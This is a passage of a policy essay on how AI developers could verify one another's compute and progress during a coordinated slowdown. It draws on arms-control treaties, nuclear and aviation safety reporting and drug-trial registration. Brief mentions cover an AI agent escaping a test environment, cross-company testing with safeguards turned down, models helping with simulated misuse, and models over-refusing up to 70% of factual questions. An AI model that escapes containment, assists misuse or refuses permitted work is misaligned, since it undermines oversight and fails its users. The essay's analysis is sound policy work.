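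Russia said it would still keep to the New START limits. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes what the United States could determine without Russian data. The United States had high confidence that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites can observe silos and submarines, which take years to build, but can't show whether a missile inside a silo carries three warheads or four.

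In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. Trump didn't take up the offer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). When the six months were up, Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

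Trump wants a new nuclear treaty that includes China. On November 19 he met Putin and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026) and laid out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). China has little reason to accept a limit now. It has more than 600 warheads (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. An AI developer in third place, if asked to slow down, could likewise ask the leaders to give up some of their lead.

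### Other regimes, from battleships to biology

Governments have tried many other combinations of declaring and checking:

| Regime | What governments declared | When | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size and building dates of replacement battleships | As each ship reached a new stage | Rivals, through spies and the press |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nothing | Never | Rivals, with seismographs and air samples |
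| Vienna Document, from 1990 | Forces in Europe, and large exercises | Yearly, and 42 days before an exercise | Other members, with a few inspections a year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from 1997 | Stockpiles, and plants handling certain chemicals | Yearly | An international inspectorate |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and, under the Additional Protocol, related industry | Regular accounts and yearly updates | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
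| Biological Weapons Convention returns, from 1987 | Secure laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks | Yearly | Nobody |

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleship building for over a decade, until Japan gave notice in 1934 and left two years later. While it was in force, navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could build. Several also built cruisers heavier than they admitted. Kaplan expects a similar shift if developers limit pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

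**The test moratorium.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no binding agreement and no inspections. On September 1, 1961, within two days of announcing that it would resume testing, the Soviet Union set off the first of more than 50 explosions in about two months. It must have been preparing for some time, but although seismographs could detect explosions, nobody was monitoring preparations. The United States resumed underground tests that month but didn't begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. Weapons designers had kept working throughout the pause, so untested ideas had accumulated, much like the software overhang that Lifland fears.

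The Vienna Document, a political agreement among European and North American states, requires them to give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and to invite observers to those with at least 13,000. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a joint exercise that Western governments thought was several times larger. The rules also exempt surprise drills from advance notice, and Russia held many of them. When Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its build-up in February 2022, Russia didn't answer, and it invaded within two weeks. The procedure didn't prevent the war, but Russia's refusal to answer was a warning.

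The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest arms-control precedent for inspecting companies with trade secrets. Governments collect declarations from chemical plants and mark how confidential each item is. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission handles disputes over leaks. Inspectors have made thousands of visits to industrial sites under these rules. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

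Undeclared chemical weapons were harder to deal with. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013 and gave them up, but investigators later found that its air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but as Baker and colleagues point out, no member ever has. Governments won't use this power for fear of a confrontation, so it doesn't deter much.

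Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mainly checked whether a country's declared uranium and plutonium were where it said they were. Iraq passed these inspections while running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited. In response, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it also report uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours. This lets them compare a country's declared material with the industry that would have produced it.

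The International Atomic Energy Agency also found discrepancies in North Korea's 1992 declaration. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused a special inspection and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the lie 14 years earlier, but other governments never agreed on a response that stopped the programme.

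The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and in most years fewer than half of its members submitted their voluntary declarations. The Soviet Union submitted declarations but left out the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of which it had hidden inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation since the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

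This is a serious problem for anyone relying on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each of 30,000 employees had independently had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it each year, the secret would almost certainly have come out within about two years, but it lasted 15. The chances weren't independent, because fear and closed borders kept everyone silent. Some governments can silence engineers in the same way, though an American company can't.

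### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals fail to make arms-control deals because the access needed to confirm compliance also exposes things an enemy could use, such as the layout of a base or a shortage of ammunition. They use this "transparency–security trade-off" to explain why rivals keep arming when both should prefer a deal, since arming often leaves them about where they began, but poorer. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because each side could let the other inspect everything.

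In their model, one state could arm secretly and another watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, τ the chance that the watcher detects it if it doesn't, k its cost and G the gain from success. S is what the deal is worth to the two sides together, which the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance, and δ is the weight on the next period. The first state can be kept from cheating only if

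δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is 0.99. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watcher needs a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the watcher needs an 87% chance of detecting it.

That sets a minimum for openness, and the trade-off sets a maximum, above which the watcher would do better to attack using what it has learned, or to build weapons of its own. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. Without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could increase the monitoring.

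The evidence comes from three periods:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.
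- **The 1920s and 1930s.** The great powers limited battleships because spies could see them under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft needed inspectors, and Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on British protection.
- **The Cold War.** Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count silos. For the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time. It proposed access to one factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

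Coe and Vaynman calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases fit the theory well, though officials who dislike inspections for other reasons have a strong incentive to cite security. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders eventually decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Some of an AI company's objections to auditors may also be pretexts.

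The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, argues in an August 2026 paper that opponents cheat and that Washington is reluctant to call them out because it wants to protect the process. The missile treaty's later history partly supports this. Inspections under it ended in 2001. By the later American account, Russia began flight-testing a banned missile in 2008, but the United States didn't publicly accuse it until 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. The think tank's account of why some agreements fail is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why so few begin. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to keep its access would be similarly reluctant to accuse that developer of cheating.

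In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds domestic politics as a factor. Uncertainty about a rival, for instance after a change of leader, can lead states to risk an agreement they would otherwise have avoided. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. Agreements are harder when military and civilian versions look alike and when the technology is used throughout the economy, because inspectors must then see much more that has nothing to do with weapons.

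Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to AI. A large cluster of chips is easy to see, but it may serve customers, researchers and the military at once, so checking one training run could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. He also thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. An inspector with good AI could learn a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports, and might learn more from the stored reports a few years later. The inspected side would then release less, which would leave more doubt and lead to demands for more access.

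Contributors to AI Frontiers took the opposite view the same month. They argue that spies can already steal most of what an inspector would see, since staff change jobs and companies' defences are weak, so opening laboratories to a rival country's inspectors would give away little more. This may be true of many methods in use today, but it is less persuasive about next month's methods, and a company that expected to improve its security would give up more than the contributors assume.

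### Missiles, chips and models

A missile is about the easiest weapon to declare, and an AI model would be among the hardest. Chips lie between them:

| | Missiles | Chips and data centres | Models and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting them | A few hundred on each side, in known places | About 20 million worldwide, mostly in large buildings | Copies look like any other files |
| Making more | Years | Months or years | Minutes to copy, weeks to improve |
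| Civilian use | Almost none | Most of their work | The same model serves customers and does research |
| What the number means | A good guide to military strength | How much work is possible, but not which work | Very little |

Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has an equally accepted way to measure whether an AI system is dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that radiation detectors at a border can pick up uranium or plutonium, while a smuggled chip gives off nothing unusual. It finds a better parallel in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

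### What developers could borrow

A baseline declaration works for chips much as it did for missiles, and serial numbers could serve as identifiers. Iraq and North Korea show that developers should declare more than their total number of chips, because a total alone is hard to disprove. They should also declare purchases, leases, power contracts and empty buildings, which an auditor can compare with the total.

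**Advance notice** of an event lets others know when to look. Daley's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. He considers notice a weaker bargain than a limit but still useful, because neither side would have to stop. The Vienna Document shows how a participant would get around such a rule, by keeping each run just below the threshold or calling it a surprise. Developers could reduce this evasion by counting the combined size of related runs and not exempting urgent ones.

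A standing commission is useful for settling ordinary disputes, which are mostly about counting rules. It needs to be able to meet and rule even when one party stays away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty modelled on arms control, would require a council to approve challenge inspections by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so a suspected country might be able to block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

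**Inspection by quota** limits how much each side has to reveal, but the number is open to bargaining, which can be a weakness. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither figure was based on seismology. The two countries also had other differences, and they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. For data centres, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest and check randomly chosen racks for tampering with monitoring devices. Because developers' logs are digital, auditors could check far more log entries each year than inspectors could visit test sites, and at much lower cost.

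### What they could not

New START's inspections could miss 25 warheads without serious consequences. A developer that misdescribed a similar share of its compute could hide a large training run, and even a small experiment might produce a method that changed which developer was ahead. Arms controllers could also accept small errors because each side could destroy the other anyway. Daley points out that a lead in AI, by contrast, might last, and that a company or country expecting such a lead would have little reason to warn anyone about it.

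The United States went nearly two years without Russian data and could still rule out a large violation. Outsiders can't rule out a large violation by an AI developer without its data, so if a developer stopped reporting, its rivals would soon know very little. Russia and the United States also undid excesses by cutting up missiles and leaving the pieces for satellites to photograph. A developer has no equivalent way to undo an excess. It can delete a model in front of witnesses, but they can't confirm that it was the only copy, and the staff will remember how they made it.

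New START's reporting timetable, though adequate for missiles, would also be too slow for AI models, because its six-monthly figures could be seven months old by the time the next set arrived. The IAEA is a better guide because it bases its timetable on how long a cheater would need to make a bomb. It aims to detect missing plutonium within a month if the metal could go straight into a bomb, and allows up to a year for uranium that would first need enriching. Developers could set their reporting intervals the same way, and would have to shorten them whenever better algorithms let a cheater finish sooner.

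## What safety reporting in nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals shows

AI developers are companies, so industries in which competitors share sensitive information may be a closer guide than treaties between states. Reactor operators see one another's inspection grades, airlines pool data from their flight recorders, and drug companies publish the start dates of their trials. In each case, the sharing began after deaths or a near-disaster.

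### Reactor grades in a private room

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to police its own standards in addition to obeying stricter federal ones. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. It described an inspection that takes five or six weeks:

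1. The plant sends in data, and a team of about 20 people spends two weeks analysing it. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. It watches staff at work and tests the operators in a control-room simulator.
3. The team writes its report and goes through it with INPO's president. INPO posts any lessons for other plants on a private website, without naming the plant.

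INPO inspects every site every two years and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. Between inspections, members report figures such as each reactor's power history and number of events, and can compare themselves with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

Once a year, INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and tells them every site's grade, which the public never sees. At the time of the oil spill report, about 40% of sites got a 1 and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 means shutting down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. This is almost exactly mutual disclosure, because each executive learns the others' grades by submitting to the same inspection.

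Leaving INPO would be expensive. The utilities' mutual insurer reads the grades at INPO's office, though it gets no copies, and charges lower premiums to plants with good grades. A utility that left would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and could lose its insurance.

INPO also needed the legal power of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff were sleeping on the job. More than two years of pressure from other companies, including letters, meetings and more inspections, didn't fix the problems, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several executives lost their jobs.

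### How much INPO achieved

Claims Journal (2010) reported that US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory puts unplanned automatic shutdowns at 7.3 per plant in 1980. By the 2000s, a typical reactor went a year without one.

INPO does not deserve all the credit. NEI, the industry's own trade body, also credits the utilities, the NRC and a change in how the NRC weighs risks in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Khan's *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* uses a simulation to estimate INPO's contribution, but every US utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no non-member US utilities to compare them with.

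The absence of another meltdown is only weak evidence that INPO made reactors safer. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If the risk of a meltdown were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time would be 64%. If INPO had halved that risk, the chance would be 80%, so a record without meltdowns is likely in either case.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a near miss. Acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Information from earlier experience had been shared, but an official review, summarised in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, concluded that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow it up.

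### What the reviewers missed at Fukushima

The 1986 Chernobyl accident led operators on both sides of the Cold War to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, which extended peer review worldwide. Its managing director explained the incentive in World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety*, saying that a chief executive who neglects safety "will risk the investment of every other".

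The World Association of Nuclear Operators and a Japanese industry body had each reviewed the Fukushima Daiichi plant twice before the tsunami of March 2011 flooded its emergency generators and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later wrote that outside reviews of its plants had mainly found improvements to make in operations, maintenance and radiation control. The reviewers were checking how well people ran the plant, but the meltdowns happened because of where its designers had put the equipment.

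The nuclear industry had relevant warnings before the Fukushima accident. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) describes a storm that flooded two reactors at Blayais in France in 1999. French plants spent seven years and €110 million on better flood protection. Japanese experts knew about Blayais but didn't rigorously re-examine their own plants. TEPCO also had a warning from Fukushima Daiichi, where a leaking seawater pipe had disabled an emergency generator in 1991.

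WANO denied that the accident was its failure but admitted gaps in its work, including emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some design issues (World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*). Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reported that WANO's chairman had suggested a tougher remedy, under which WANO would no longer have to keep a known problem confidential if the operator made no progress on it. Two years later his successor, Régaldo, was still promising members confidentiality. In *WANO actions to reinforce the Operators Safety Culture worldwide* (2013), Régaldo said WANO would review plants every four years, and that its board or a group of chief executives would speak to anyone who neglected their obligations.

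Evaluators at AI companies face the same problem of scope, since none of OpenAI's four assessors is measuring its pace.

### Telling NASA instead of the regulator

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

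The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to admit them to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, and NASA's analysts may phone for details. They then remove the name, return the identifying slip to the sender as proof of the report, and add the rest to a public database.

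If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the person can use the slip to prove they reported it. The FAA will waive the penalty if they reported within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately, and have had no other violation in five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The scheme has received about two million reports. An AI engineer who saw an agent escape from a test environment could report it to a similar scheme, and other developers could learn about the flaw without learning whose it was. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. An AI scheme would spread warnings but couldn't show whether a developer had slowed down.

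Schemes that promise protection are also fragile. American and Delta once withdrew from a similar programme for airline employees because of concerns about pilots being punished, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. Reports can also be collected but poorly used. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) describes how government auditors found that the FAA was collecting air traffic controllers' reports without using them effectively to improve safety.

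### Pooled flight data and the 83% claim

Flight recorders collect data without anyone having to choose what to report. Since 2007 US airlines have pooled this data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which also includes employees' confidential reports (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013). A nonprofit, MITRE, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but not with a named competitor, and at first even the FAA's inspectors had little access. By 2019 ASIAS members included 47 airlines and five manufacturers (NBAA, 2019).

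Pooling safety reports reveals hazards that no airline would notice alone. If each of 20 airlines gets two false terrain alarms a year on the same approach, each may put them down to chance, but 40 alarms in one place suggest that the route needs changing.

The best-known result comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials formed in 1997. The team says the fatality risk on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The measure counts a crash that kills everyone aboard as 1 and one that kills a quarter of them as 0.25, then divides the total by the number of flights.

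Most of that fall can't be due to ASIAS, which began only a year before the period ended. The team chose its early safety measures largely by studying past accidents, which investigators had already made public. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. Sharing probably helped the industry agree on what to fix first, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

A later accident shows that having safety data does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times in about three years. The records existed before the crash, but nobody had changed the helicopter route.

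### What Boeing kept back

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a new automatic system relying on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Most pilots had never heard of the system because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus and wanted to sell the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed that training. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

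Airlines and manufacturers had shared safety data for years before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But the crucial facts concerned an unreleased product in a commercial race, and Boeing had a strong reason to keep them to itself. A slowdown in AI would depend on this kind of information. Even after the first crash, the facts didn't come out fast enough. The FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

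The Deepwater Horizon commission praised the FAA for letting manufacturers' own engineers approve technical data on its behalf, which it saw as a good way to share experts. Such engineers know more than a regulator's staff, but the manufacturer still pays them. After the 737 MAX crashes, congressional investigators blamed the practice for weakening the FAA's oversight of the plane, and Congress tightened the rules.

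### Compelling drug companies to publish

Drug companies used to decide for themselves which trials to publish. In 2004 New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding trials in which an antidepressant had failed to help children. Leading medical journals then announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it at the start. The journals had no legal power, but researchers wanted to publish in them. Registrations on the US government's website, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose by 73% between May and October 2005, when the policy took effect.

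A 2007 law went further. Sponsors must register most trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post the results within a year of finishing. Anderson and colleagues measured early compliance in 2015, and DeVito and colleagues did so again in 2020 after a stricter rule had taken effect. The newest figure comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA (2026):

| Trials | Results posted on time | Results posted by the date of the count |
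|---|---|---|
| Finished in 2008–2012 | 13% | 38% |
| Due in 2018–2019, under the stricter rule | 41% | 64% |
| Overdue in early 2026, after the first formal notices | Not given | 70% |

The three counts used different definitions, so they show only a rough trend. They also come from a period of very light enforcement. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FDA sent 57 warning letters about missing results between 2013 and 2021, and that more than 90% of the recipients complied. Half of them did so within about three weeks, according to CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says*. Yet more than 4,000 trials still lacked results, about 70 for every letter.

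RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* reports that the FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for not publishing trial results, but had never done so by January 2024. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. A law requiring AI developers to publish their figures would need someone to check every report and write promptly to any developer whose report was missing.

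Of these schemes, only drug trial registration reveals the pace of development. A competitor can look up which drug a company is testing, on how many patients, when the trial began and when it should finish. Drug companies can tolerate this largely because patents stop others from copying the drug, whereas AI developers mostly rely on secrecy to protect their methods. The law also exempts the earliest drug trials from reporting and lets a company delay posting results for a product that regulators haven't yet approved.

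### Pooling by choice, and during the pandemic

Drug companies also share some data voluntarily, mainly when they give up little by doing so. Some pool data on patients who received a placebo or a standard treatment, which reveals nothing about a new drug. From 2019 to 2022, ten companies in a European project called MELLODDY jointly trained an AI model on their chemical libraries, while each kept its data on its own machines. The model became about 4% better at classifying molecules. This was a small gain for three years' work, but the project showed that rivals can learn from one another's confidential data without handing it over.

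In July 2020 the US Justice Department told six makers of antibody treatments for COVID-19, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories, capacity and raw materials. The companies promised not to exchange prices or production costs, and the clearance was only for the pandemic. They wanted to produce more medicine faster, whereas AI developers seeking similar clearance would be asking to develop their products more slowly.

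Vaccine makers came closer to pacing. In September 2020 the heads of nine companies competing to be first publicly pledged to seek approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge was easy to keep because regulators would have rejected a vaccine without such a trial, so no company could get ahead by breaking it.

That same week, AstraZeneca paused its trials after a participant fell ill. Its US trial stayed paused for nearly seven weeks while an independent board and the FDA reviewed the case. Pfizer and Moderna continued their trials during that time. A company can therefore pause while its competitors continue, at least when it has a specific illness to investigate and outsiders can tell it when to restart.

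### Where the comparison fails

Reactor operators help a badly run competitor because its accident could close their own plants. After Fukushima, Germany decided to shut all its reactors. AI companies don't yet depend on one another in this way. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told ABC News that people don't tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". After a moderate accident at OpenAI, some customers might move to Anthropic. A catastrophe would hurt every developer, but reactor operators founded INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

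Newcomers feel this dependence less, even in nuclear power. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Most would-be builders have never run a reactor. A young AI company trying to catch up might likewise see a joint disclosure scheme as a burden that mainly protects established firms.

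Competition can also discourage companies from sharing safety information. In 1979 most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping one another. Oil companies do compete, and the Deepwater Horizon commission expected them to worry about trade secrets and antitrust claims. It still recommended a safety institute like INPO, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but the companies set up their safety centre inside the lobby group.

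The commission also warned against self-policing without a regulator. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The White House accord that AI companies signed in September leaves them in a similar position, since it creates no legal duties.

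The biggest difference is that none of these companies had to give up a lead. Safety usually saves a power station money, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate in Camacho's article. In a slowdown, the leading AI developer would have to forgo the product it most wants to sell. INPO's record is good evidence that companies will share embarrassing facts, but we can infer little from it about whether they would hold back for one another.

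### What AI developers already share

AI developers meet some of the conditions. They have outside reviewers on their premises, and California and the European Union require them to report serious incidents. They also publish accounts of some failures. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and explained how its tests had missed the problem. That November Anthropic revealed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. In both cases the company chose what to disclose and when. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers some threats, but in March 2026 Felstead still listed the routine exchange of incidents and near misses among the things developers could do.

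The best example of joint testing is the summer 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards turned down. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. Both companies published results unflattering to themselves. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow safety testing.

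The two companies could therefore cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute. They have no equivalent of INPO's grades, no insurer that charges more for bad grades, and no neutral body like NASA where their engineers can report mistakes without fear of punishment. Testing each other's unreleased models, which they did not do in 2025, would also show each company how far ahead the other was. Drug companies reveal similar information to competitors when they register a trial, but they have patents to protect them.

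## Exchanging figures between American and Chinese developers

Anthropic's June conditions for a slowdown included laboratories in more than one country, and the second country would have to be China. Even if American developers agreed on limits, admitted auditors and survived the antitrust suits, Chinese developers could keep advancing. How long the Americans could hold back without falling behind depends on how far ahead they are, and estimates of their lead vary widely.

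### The gap in models and in compute

American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, so the gap between downloadable and closed models is a useful second measure. Epoch AI found that this second gap had averaged four months since January 2026.

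Comparisons of test scores make China look closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the two countries' top models had almost disappeared, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the figure as 2.7%. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. But a few per cent can take months to make up. The four-month gap Epoch AI found was eight points, or about 5% of the leading models' scores.

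The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI revived the argument in July with Kimi K3, a downloadable model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) writes that K3 ranked third on one independent index a day after its announcement, behind a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published. These comparisons leave out the unreleased models that companies in both countries have.

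If American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese companies kept their present pace, a four-month lead would last eight months and a 14-month lead would last 28. Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the United States would pause even if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*).

China is much further behind in compute. It has about 5% of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, or 22% if all the chips belonging to smaller companies and unknown owners are Chinese too. Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a two-generation gap in chips and concludes that US export controls do hinder Chinese developers, who have adapted by training offshore and making their algorithms more efficient.

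This difference would complicate any shared limit on compute. A cap low enough to slow OpenAI might be higher than any Chinese developer's total, so China could accept it without slowing down.

### American barriers

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt, but an evaluator with staff of several nationalities could still need a licence for some of them.

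The government can also extend its controls suddenly. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for all users. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but as of mid-July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier Mythos model.

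Security agencies use these models too. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A complete log of an American developer's computing jobs might therefore include work that the US government would not let a Chinese inspector see. China also has reason to doubt that an American company's promises would bind the agencies using its models.

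US rules on chips keep changing. In January the administration reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China while Congress was considering limits on renting advanced chips remotely, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* explains. A Chinese company that declared its rented chips would show Congress which suppliers to cut off.

### Chinese barriers

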